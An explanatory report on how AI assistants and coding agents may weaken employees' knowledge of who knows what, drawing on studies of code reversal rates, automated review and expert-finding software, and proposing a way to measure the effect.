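At the company that doubled its output, He et al. found that the share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if people were catching fewer errors. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that the quality of the code didn't suddenly collapse. If agents had been regularly breaking the login page, customers would have complained and someone would have undone the changes.

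But a company usually reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, so the reversal rate depends on both how many errors there are and how many of them people catch. Suppose 10 percent of changes contain an error, people catch 32 percent of these errors after the changes go live, and the company reverses every change whose error they catch. It then reverses 3.2 percent of all changes. If the share of changes with an error rose to 21 percent but people caught only 15 percent of the errors, the company would still reverse about 3.2 percent. Nothing shows that this happened at the company, but a flat reversal rate can't rule it out.

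The rate also excludes errors that people fix with a new change instead of reversing the old one. It counts a misspelled button and a month of wrong invoices equally. It also leaves out slow damage such as technical debt, because people rarely reverse a change that works, even if it will make later work harder. The deleted invoices might go unnoticed until an auditor asks for them. By then, so much other code may depend on the change that the company can't simply undo it.

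### Can automated checks replace the expert?

A company may not need a person to catch an error if a machine can do it. Programmers write tests, which run a program on examples and compare the results with the right answers. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program always meets a written requirement, even in cases nobody thought to test. Another AI system can also check an agent's changes for mistakes.

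These checks work well when someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like. A machine can then check every change, and nobody has to know who the billing expert is. If most of agents' errors can be caught this way, a weaker directory would do little harm.

Automated checks are less useful when the right answer depends on something nobody has written down. The agent's change would pass a test that no customer gets two invoices for the same month, and a formal proof of that rule would also succeed. Neither would catch the mistake, because the rule itself leaves out what finance needs at the end of the month.

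| Error in the billing code | Could an automated check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The program crashes when an invoice is empty | Yes, with a simple test |
| The total doesn't match the items on the invoice | Yes, with a test or a proof |
| The agent deletes an invoice that finance needs | Only if someone has written down that finance needs it |
| The new rule breaks a promise a salesperson made to a customer by telephone | Probably not |

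Once Tomas explains what finance needs, the engineer can turn it into a test that protects the code for years, even after Tomas leaves. Automated checks can therefore reduce how often a company needs to find the expert, but someone still has to find him before the test is written and again whenever the rule changes.

A second AI system has a similar limitation. Suppose the agent's own check and a separate AI reviewer each catch 80 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96 percent. But if neither has information about what finance needs, both would miss the deleted invoice, and so would a third reviewer with the same information.

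AI reviewers could still be valuable if they made people suspicious more often. In the example with a poor directory and less skilled experts, raising the chance of doubt from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the share of errors caught from 15 to 27 percent. Companies that are better at finding their experts would gain more. With a good directory and skilled experts, the same change would increase the share from 32 to 58 percent.

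How much unwritten knowledge matters will also change. In 2025, an engineer told Anderson and colleagues that AI couldn't see what a company's code base was like and so couldn't follow its established practices. That complaint is partly out of date, because newer agents can read much more of a company's code and documents. But even an agent that reads everything can still miss what Tomas has told people and never written down.

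The reversal rate didn't rise at the company where 84 percent of changes got an automated review. The automated reviewers might have caught the errors that people used to catch, which would suggest that machines can take over the checking, or those errors might have gone unnoticed. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers, according to He and colleagues.

### From a question to a missed error

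None of these studies follows the whole path from someone asking AI instead of a colleague to an agent's error going uncaught. They measure how closely people review work or how well people perform without AI, but not whether someone with a doubt knows whom to ask. In the radio experiments, groups made fewer errors when members knew each other's skills, but the students were checking their own work, not an agent's.

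Anderson comes closest to connecting the steps because he has studied both technical debt and teams that lose track of who knows what. But he studied them separately, with different colleagues, through interviews and simulations. He did not test whether teams that lose track of their experts miss more errors as a result.

A long randomized trial of an AI assistant could test this if it measured missed errors as well as directory accuracy. Researchers would plant known errors in practice changes that never go live, much as Wiles and the BCG researchers did with documents. They would then record who doubted each change, whom that person asked and whether the colleague recognized the error. These records would give real values for the three chances in the example. The planted errors would have to be rare, because people who expect them look harder than usual.

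## Can software keep the record of who knows what instead?

If the engineer doubts an agent's change but doesn't know whom to ask, software could give her Tomas's name. Programmers have built software for this since the early 1990s, with mixed results. Language models remove some of the old obstacles because they can interpret ordinary messages and documents. But a person can find an expert through software without remembering anything about him afterward, so a company could have a better record while its staff know less about each other.

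### What earlier systems taught

Answer Garden, an early example from MIT, combined a database of answers with a way to reach experts. Users answered a branching series of questions to narrow down their problem. If the database had no answer, they could type a question, which the system forwarded anonymously to a suitable expert. The expert replied by email and could add the answer to the database.

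*Augmenting the Organizational Memory* (Ackerman, 1994) describes a trial of Answer Garden with programmers who were learning or using a system for building graphical interfaces. Of 59 potential users, 35 tried it, and they wrote to an expert in about half of their 194 sessions. They were generally satisfied if they got a correct answer quickly, and many liked being able to ask anonymously.

One of them, after checking the manuals and asking people nearby, went straight to Answer Garden "instead of trying to guess someone who would likely know the answer". This saved time, but people also learn who knows what by guessing and finding out whether they were right. Ackerman thought that if companies used such a system to stop people from interrupting experts, both sides might also lose social contact, since people drop by a colleague's office for more than information.

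Five of the seven experts feared getting too many questions, but none of the outside experts got more than two a week, though some used their right to refuse questions for almost half of the trial. *BlueReach*, a case study of software that connected employees of a large organization with experts by live chat, reports the same fear, but use of the software also stayed fairly low and didn't grow much. Too few questions may be a more common problem than too many, at least when people have to open a separate program to ask. An assistant that everyone already uses all day could send Tomas far more questions, especially if it always recommends him.

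About a third of Answer Garden's users had trouble with the level of the answers, which were too basic or advanced, or too general or specific. Ackerman suspects that the awkwardness of asking had helped prevent this. A beginner who is afraid of wasting an expert's time asks someone slightly more experienced, who is more likely to explain things at the right level. Software that always picks the leading expert bypasses these less senior colleagues.

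McDonald and Ackerman (1998) spent five months at a medium-sized software firm studying how employees found experts. Employees first thought of possible candidates, then chose among them, and widened the search if their first choice couldn't help. For example, the engineer might think of three people who know billing, rule out one who is too busy and another who was short with her last time, and then ask Tomas. A list of skills would help her only with the first step. McDonald and Ackerman later designed a recommender that separated finding candidates from choosing among them.

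IBM's SmallBlue dealt with two other weaknesses of the early systems. Employees rarely update skills profiles by hand, so SmallBlue inferred expertise from the emails and chats of people who had agreed to take part. People also hesitate to write to strangers, so it showed the shortest chain of acquaintances between the searcher and the expert, and the searcher could ask someone they knew for an introduction.

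By about 2009, nearly 5,000 IBM employees had installed SmallBlue. They had sent messages to almost 350,000 people, close to the company's whole workforce, so employees who had never agreed to take part could appear in a colleague's archive. Sundaresan suggests that people may share less if a central system can see everything they contribute. The evidence he cites is mixed. In one study of military officers, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, but another study found more knowledge sharing where monitoring was meant to help employees develop.

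### How a language model infers expertise

Older software often depended on matching words, so a search for "double invoice" could miss a message about "retrying declined cards". A language model can recognize that the two are related. A typical system might work like this:

1. The software collects the material it has permission to read, such as code changes, documents and chat messages.
2. It links each item to people. Tomas wrote one change to the billing code, reviewed another and answered a colleague's question about a third.
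3. A language model describes the subject of each item. The software may also turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. When the engineer asks about double invoices, the software turns her question into an embedding too and looks for the closest items.
5. It adds up the evidence for each person, perhaps giving more weight to recent work, and shows her the most likely expert.

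The software relies on what people have written down, so it may miss an expert who works mostly by telephone. Someone who asks about refunds every week may leave more messages on the subject than the specialist who answers. A good model can usually distinguish questions from answers, but it can't tell whether an answer that nobody followed up was right. Code is also weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be, because an agent may have written a change that carries Tomas's name.

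A small test in Japan shows both the promise of such systems and some of their errors. *Development of a LLM-Based Organizational Activity Awareness System* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that asked members of a small venture linked to a university laboratory how their work was going. It combined their answers with activity in Slack, the group's chat program, and sent everyone a report the next day. The cycle ran four times in about two weeks, and seven people completed the study.

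Members' average agreement that they understood who was involved in which projects rose from 2.57 out of 7 before the trial to 5.57 afterward. Their ratings of how well they understood each other's specialized knowledge rose almost as much, from 2.71 to 5.43, but with only seven people this second change was not statistically significant. They rated the accuracy of the reports at 5.5 out of 7.

However, the chatbot sometimes confused one person's actions with another's, or mistook last week's meeting for today's. It treated every project as having its own Slack channel, so the reports contained some errors when a project didn't. Members who gave short answers also got less coverage.

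Ito and colleagues had no comparison group without the chatbot and didn't test what members knew about each other. People who have just read four reports about their colleagues' work may also feel better informed than they are. Still, everyone received the reports, whether or not they had a question. Like the sheet of skills in the radio experiment, the reports gave people information to remember instead of an answer to look up.

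### Hivemind and knowledge without a meeting

Hivemind, Sundaresan's system for relaying knowledge between colleagues' assistants, is meant to avoid a central store of everyone's messages. Each person's AI memory stays on their own system. Two colleagues have to agree to connect, and each chooses which subjects to share. Their software then exchanges short descriptions of those subjects every day, so each assistant has a fairly current index of what the other could provide.

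When Alice asks a question, her assistant uses these descriptions to decide whose software to contact. Bob's software searches his stored memory, removes anything he has marked as private, and sends back the rest with his name attached. If it finds nothing, it can point Alice's assistant to Carol. A central server passes along the encrypted messages. It can't read them, but it records who is connected to whom, which subjects they share, and when their software communicates.

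Sundaresan built a working prototype that passed all nine of its scripted tests, which were run on one computer with three invented users. In one test, Alice searched for a "pharmaceutical compound registry" and got the right notes from Bob, although he had filed them under "drug-discovery". In others, Carol's private notes stayed private, and Bob could cut off Alice's access within seconds.

These tests show that the software does what Sundaresan designed it to do. They involved no real users and no comparison with other ways of finding the same information, so they can't show whether it would help a company. The next planned step is to interview five to eight knowledge management specialists about the design, but those interviews wouldn't measure how the software affects employees.

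If Hivemind worked well, Alice might gradually learn what Bob knows from seeing his name on the notes, but Bob would learn little about her. The design also doesn't yet pass new information to the person responsible for it. Nor does it show how reliable someone is on a subject, so Alice would have to judge Bob's reliability herself, which is harder if they have never spoken.

Hivemind also depends on relationships that people form outside it. It has no public list of users or subjects, so users can't search it for strangers, and a new employee starts with no connections. If assistants replaced many of the conversations through which colleagues come to trust each other, people might form fewer of the connections Hivemind needs.

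Having to agree to connect their assistants could give two people a reason to talk. If Bob's software points to Carol, Alice may have to approach her before their assistants can exchange anything. But Sundaresan also suggests that an administrator could set up connections for whole teams. That would be more convenient, but it would remove one of the few reasons the design gives people to contact each other.

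The prototype can show which subjects depend on a single person, so a company might discover, before Tomas resigns, that only he understands failed payments. After he left, his colleagues could search his stored memory for a limited time, but they couldn't ask him what he had meant.

Hivemind probably wouldn't have saved the invoices that the agent deleted. It can pass on only what has come up in somebody's work with an AI, and Tomas may never have told his assistant what finance needs at the end of the month. Even if he had, one of the two assistants would have had to recognize that this was relevant to a change in the billing code. Sundaresan acknowledges that the design doesn't solve this problem, which earlier research identified as a major reason knowledge fails to spread within companies.

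### Can an AI belong to a transactive memory system?

People use notebooks and databases to remember things but don't usually count them as members of the team. An AI assistant is harder to classify. Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) studied two coaching chatbots in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*. MAX helped children with asthma, along with their families and medical staff. PEACH helped adults change aspects of their personality over ten weeks.

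Hopf and colleagues concluded from interviews, user feedback and study reports that people treat an AI as part of the team's transactive memory when it is good enough at the task, but use it more like a notebook when the task is too hard for it. MAX also kept some record of who did what. It stored which relative was helping each child, prompted the child to do certain activities with that person, and texted the relative. Families filmed the child using an inhaler so that an asthma expert could check the technique.

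The chatbot created some contact between patients and health professionals, though it handled nearly all of the conversation itself. Of 15,152 turns in the patients' chats, only 74 were between a patient and a professional. Hopf and colleagues report that some exchanges between patients and professionals would not have happened without the AI, for example because it raised subjects that patients were embarrassed to mention. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so we can't tell whether patients and professionals talked more or less overall.

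Meske and colleagues interviewed people whose assistants forgot them between conversations, and found less of a partnership. People checked an assistant's claims about unfamiliar subjects, whereas one interviewee assumed that a supervisor was right. Meske and colleagues suggest that a person's directory entry for an AI includes a kind of warning about when to verify its answers.

The two studies probably disagree largely because they examined different software. MAX's designers gave it a defined job and a record of the people involved, while the interviewees used general assistants that had neither. Whether an AI can belong to a transactive memory system therefore depends on its design, and the answer may change as more assistants get lasting memories.

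Some workplace assistants already use a limited directory. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an assistant that takes part in Slack conversations and has its own memory. At Anthropic, it checks marketing documents for legal problems and calls in the appropriate lawyer when one needs a decision. It also once searched months of messages for sales staff who had requested a new feature for a customer. In about 26 minutes, it listed roughly 24 customer accounts, with the name and team of each person who had asked.

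That list is a small directory of who knows which customers, and assembling it by hand would have taken much longer. But if employees always let the assistant find the right colleague, the company depends on the assistant as it might once have depended on a well-connected manager, and has the same problem if the assistant becomes unavailable.

Treating AI as a partner can also confuse measurement. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, asked 891 college students how well they divided and coordinated work with an AI tool, using questions based partly on transactive memory research. A student could score highly without knowing what any other student can do. An employer using a similar questionnaire would learn how well its staff work with AI, but not whether they could find Tomas.

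### Designs that could preserve contact

A company can choose how its assistant handles questions. The table compares four options by who could learn something from each.

| Design | What the person asking learns about the expert | What the expert learns about the person asking | What bystanders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person behind an answer | His name and one subject he knows | Nothing, unless the software notifies him | Nothing |
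| Answer in a shared channel | Something, if the answer names him or he joins in | Something, if he reads the channel | Who is asking about what, and who replies |
| Refer the question when the AI is unsure | A good deal, if they talk | A good deal, if they talk | Little |
| Rotate the people who review work | How the reviewer thinks about a problem | What the other person is working on | Something, if they can read the review |

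Naming the source is probably the easiest of these. Hivemind's tests show that software can do it, and Answer Garden's users relied on the expert's identity to judge whether an answer was likely to be right. But naming experts also changed how some of them wrote. Four of the seven gave long, formal answers, partly because they saw each answer as a public sign of their competence. No known study has tested whether people remember the names an AI shows them or contact those colleagues later.

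The best evidence for shared channels is indirect. Leonardi found that employees learned who knew what from messages they could see, but those messages were between people. Todorova describes an AI answering where colleagues can read along, but doesn't measure what they learn from it. Two of the three employees in that account also give the assistant work in private channels, so having a shared tool doesn't guarantee that people will use it in public.

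Embarrassment may be one reason people avoid asking in public, since Answer Garden's users liked asking anonymously. A company could let people ask in private, then offer to post the question and answer without the asker's name. Coworkers would still learn who the expert was, but not who had asked.

A modern assistant could estimate how likely its answer is to be right and name a colleague when the estimate is too low, which would send people to experts when their help is most useful. Answer Garden did something similar whenever its database had no answer. How well this works depends on the estimate. An agent could rate deleting the second invoice as very likely to be right because nothing it has read mentions what finance needs. So a company might also require a person's approval for certain kinds of change, such as deleting financial records, however high the agent's estimate is.

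Referrals will also become rarer as assistants improve. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions a month and the assistant refers 20 percent of them to colleagues, producing 200 conversations. If a better model needs to refer only 5 percent, 150 of those conversations disappear, even though nobody has changed the policy.

In Anthropic's legal reviews, after the assistant settled one of its own queries by searching internal documents, a lawyer told it to try this every time. Reviews that used to take a day or longer now take about 30 minutes. This helps marketing staff with a deadline, but it probably also gives them fewer reasons to talk to a lawyer. A company that wants to preserve some contact could have the assistant refer a small share of the questions it could answer to a person, but there is no known evidence on whether employees would accept the delay.

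Rotating reviewers would put colleagues in contact even when nobody has a question. If a different colleague reviewed the engineer's work each month, she would see how more people think, and they would see what she does. Unlike swapping jobs, this wouldn't make anyone's existing beliefs about who knows what out of date. At the online retailer, engineers who sat with their teammates got more feedback, and from a wider range of people. But nobody assigned those reviewers by rotation or tested what the engineers learned about them.

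A reviewer who doesn't know billing may also miss errors that Tomas would catch. Companies could have the rotating reviewer work alongside the usual one, at least on some changes. This would take more time, which is a serious drawback where each reviewer already has twice as many changes to read as before.

### How to measure the directory

An organization can find out whether its directory is getting worse by comparing the people its employees name as experts with what those people really know. It needs to do this before and after it introduces an AI assistant, and it should introduce the assistant in some departments earlier than in others. The procedure could work as follows:

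1. Choose specific problems that matter to the company, such as a customer who gets two invoices after a failed payment. Include some subjects whose experts have recently changed, because outdated beliefs are most likely there.
2. Find out who can solve them. Give short practical problems to the people whom colleagues name, the people whom the software names, and a random sample of other staff. The random sample can reveal experts whom everybody has overlooked. The people who mark the answers shouldn't know who wrote them.
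3. Ask employees whom they would go to with each problem. They first answer from memory, and then with whatever tools they normally use.
4. Give departments the assistant in random order, and repeat the questions every few months for at least a year.

Having employees answer both from memory and with tools separates what they know from what they can look up. The table shows made-up figures for the share of problems where employees named someone who could solve them.

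| When and where | From memory | With their usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| All departments, before the rollout | 60% | 65% |
| Departments with the assistant, a year later | 48% | 80% |
| Departments still waiting for it, a year later | 58% | 66% |

When employees answered from memory, the score fell by 12 points in departments with the assistant and by 2 points in those without it, so the assistant's estimated effect is a loss of 10 points. When they could use tools, the score rose by 15 points in departments with the assistant and by 1 point in those without it, for an estimated gain of 14. In this example, the company has become better at finding experts even though its employees know less about each other.

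Whether that is a good exchange depends on how people work. An engineer who knows she needs a billing expert can use the software to find one. But if she remembers that Tomas once complained about month-end invoices, she may question a change she would otherwise have approved. Software that only responds to questions can't help her with that. Planting errors in practice changes would test this too.

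The company would need about 390 answers from each set of departments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 58 and 48 percent. If everyone answered five questions, that would be about 80 people in each set. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same person or department tend to be alike. It should also count blank answers as failures, so that forgetting colleagues can't raise anyone's score.

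The comparison may understate the harm. Employees still waiting for the assistant can lose contact with colleagues in other departments who stop asking them questions, just as Microsoft's employees were affected by where their colleagues worked. The waiting departments' scores would then fall too, and the difference between the two groups would shrink. Comparing each department with its own earlier score would help reveal this, though other changes at the company could also lower the scores.

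Employees also need to trust the test. If Tomas thinks a poor result could affect his pay, he may refuse to take part, or he may get help with the answers. Researchers from outside the company could keep individual results confidential and report only totals.

A company has to take the first measurement before it rolls out the assistant. Once everyone has one, the company can still compare how well people find experts with and without it, but it can no longer measure how much they knew before the rollout.
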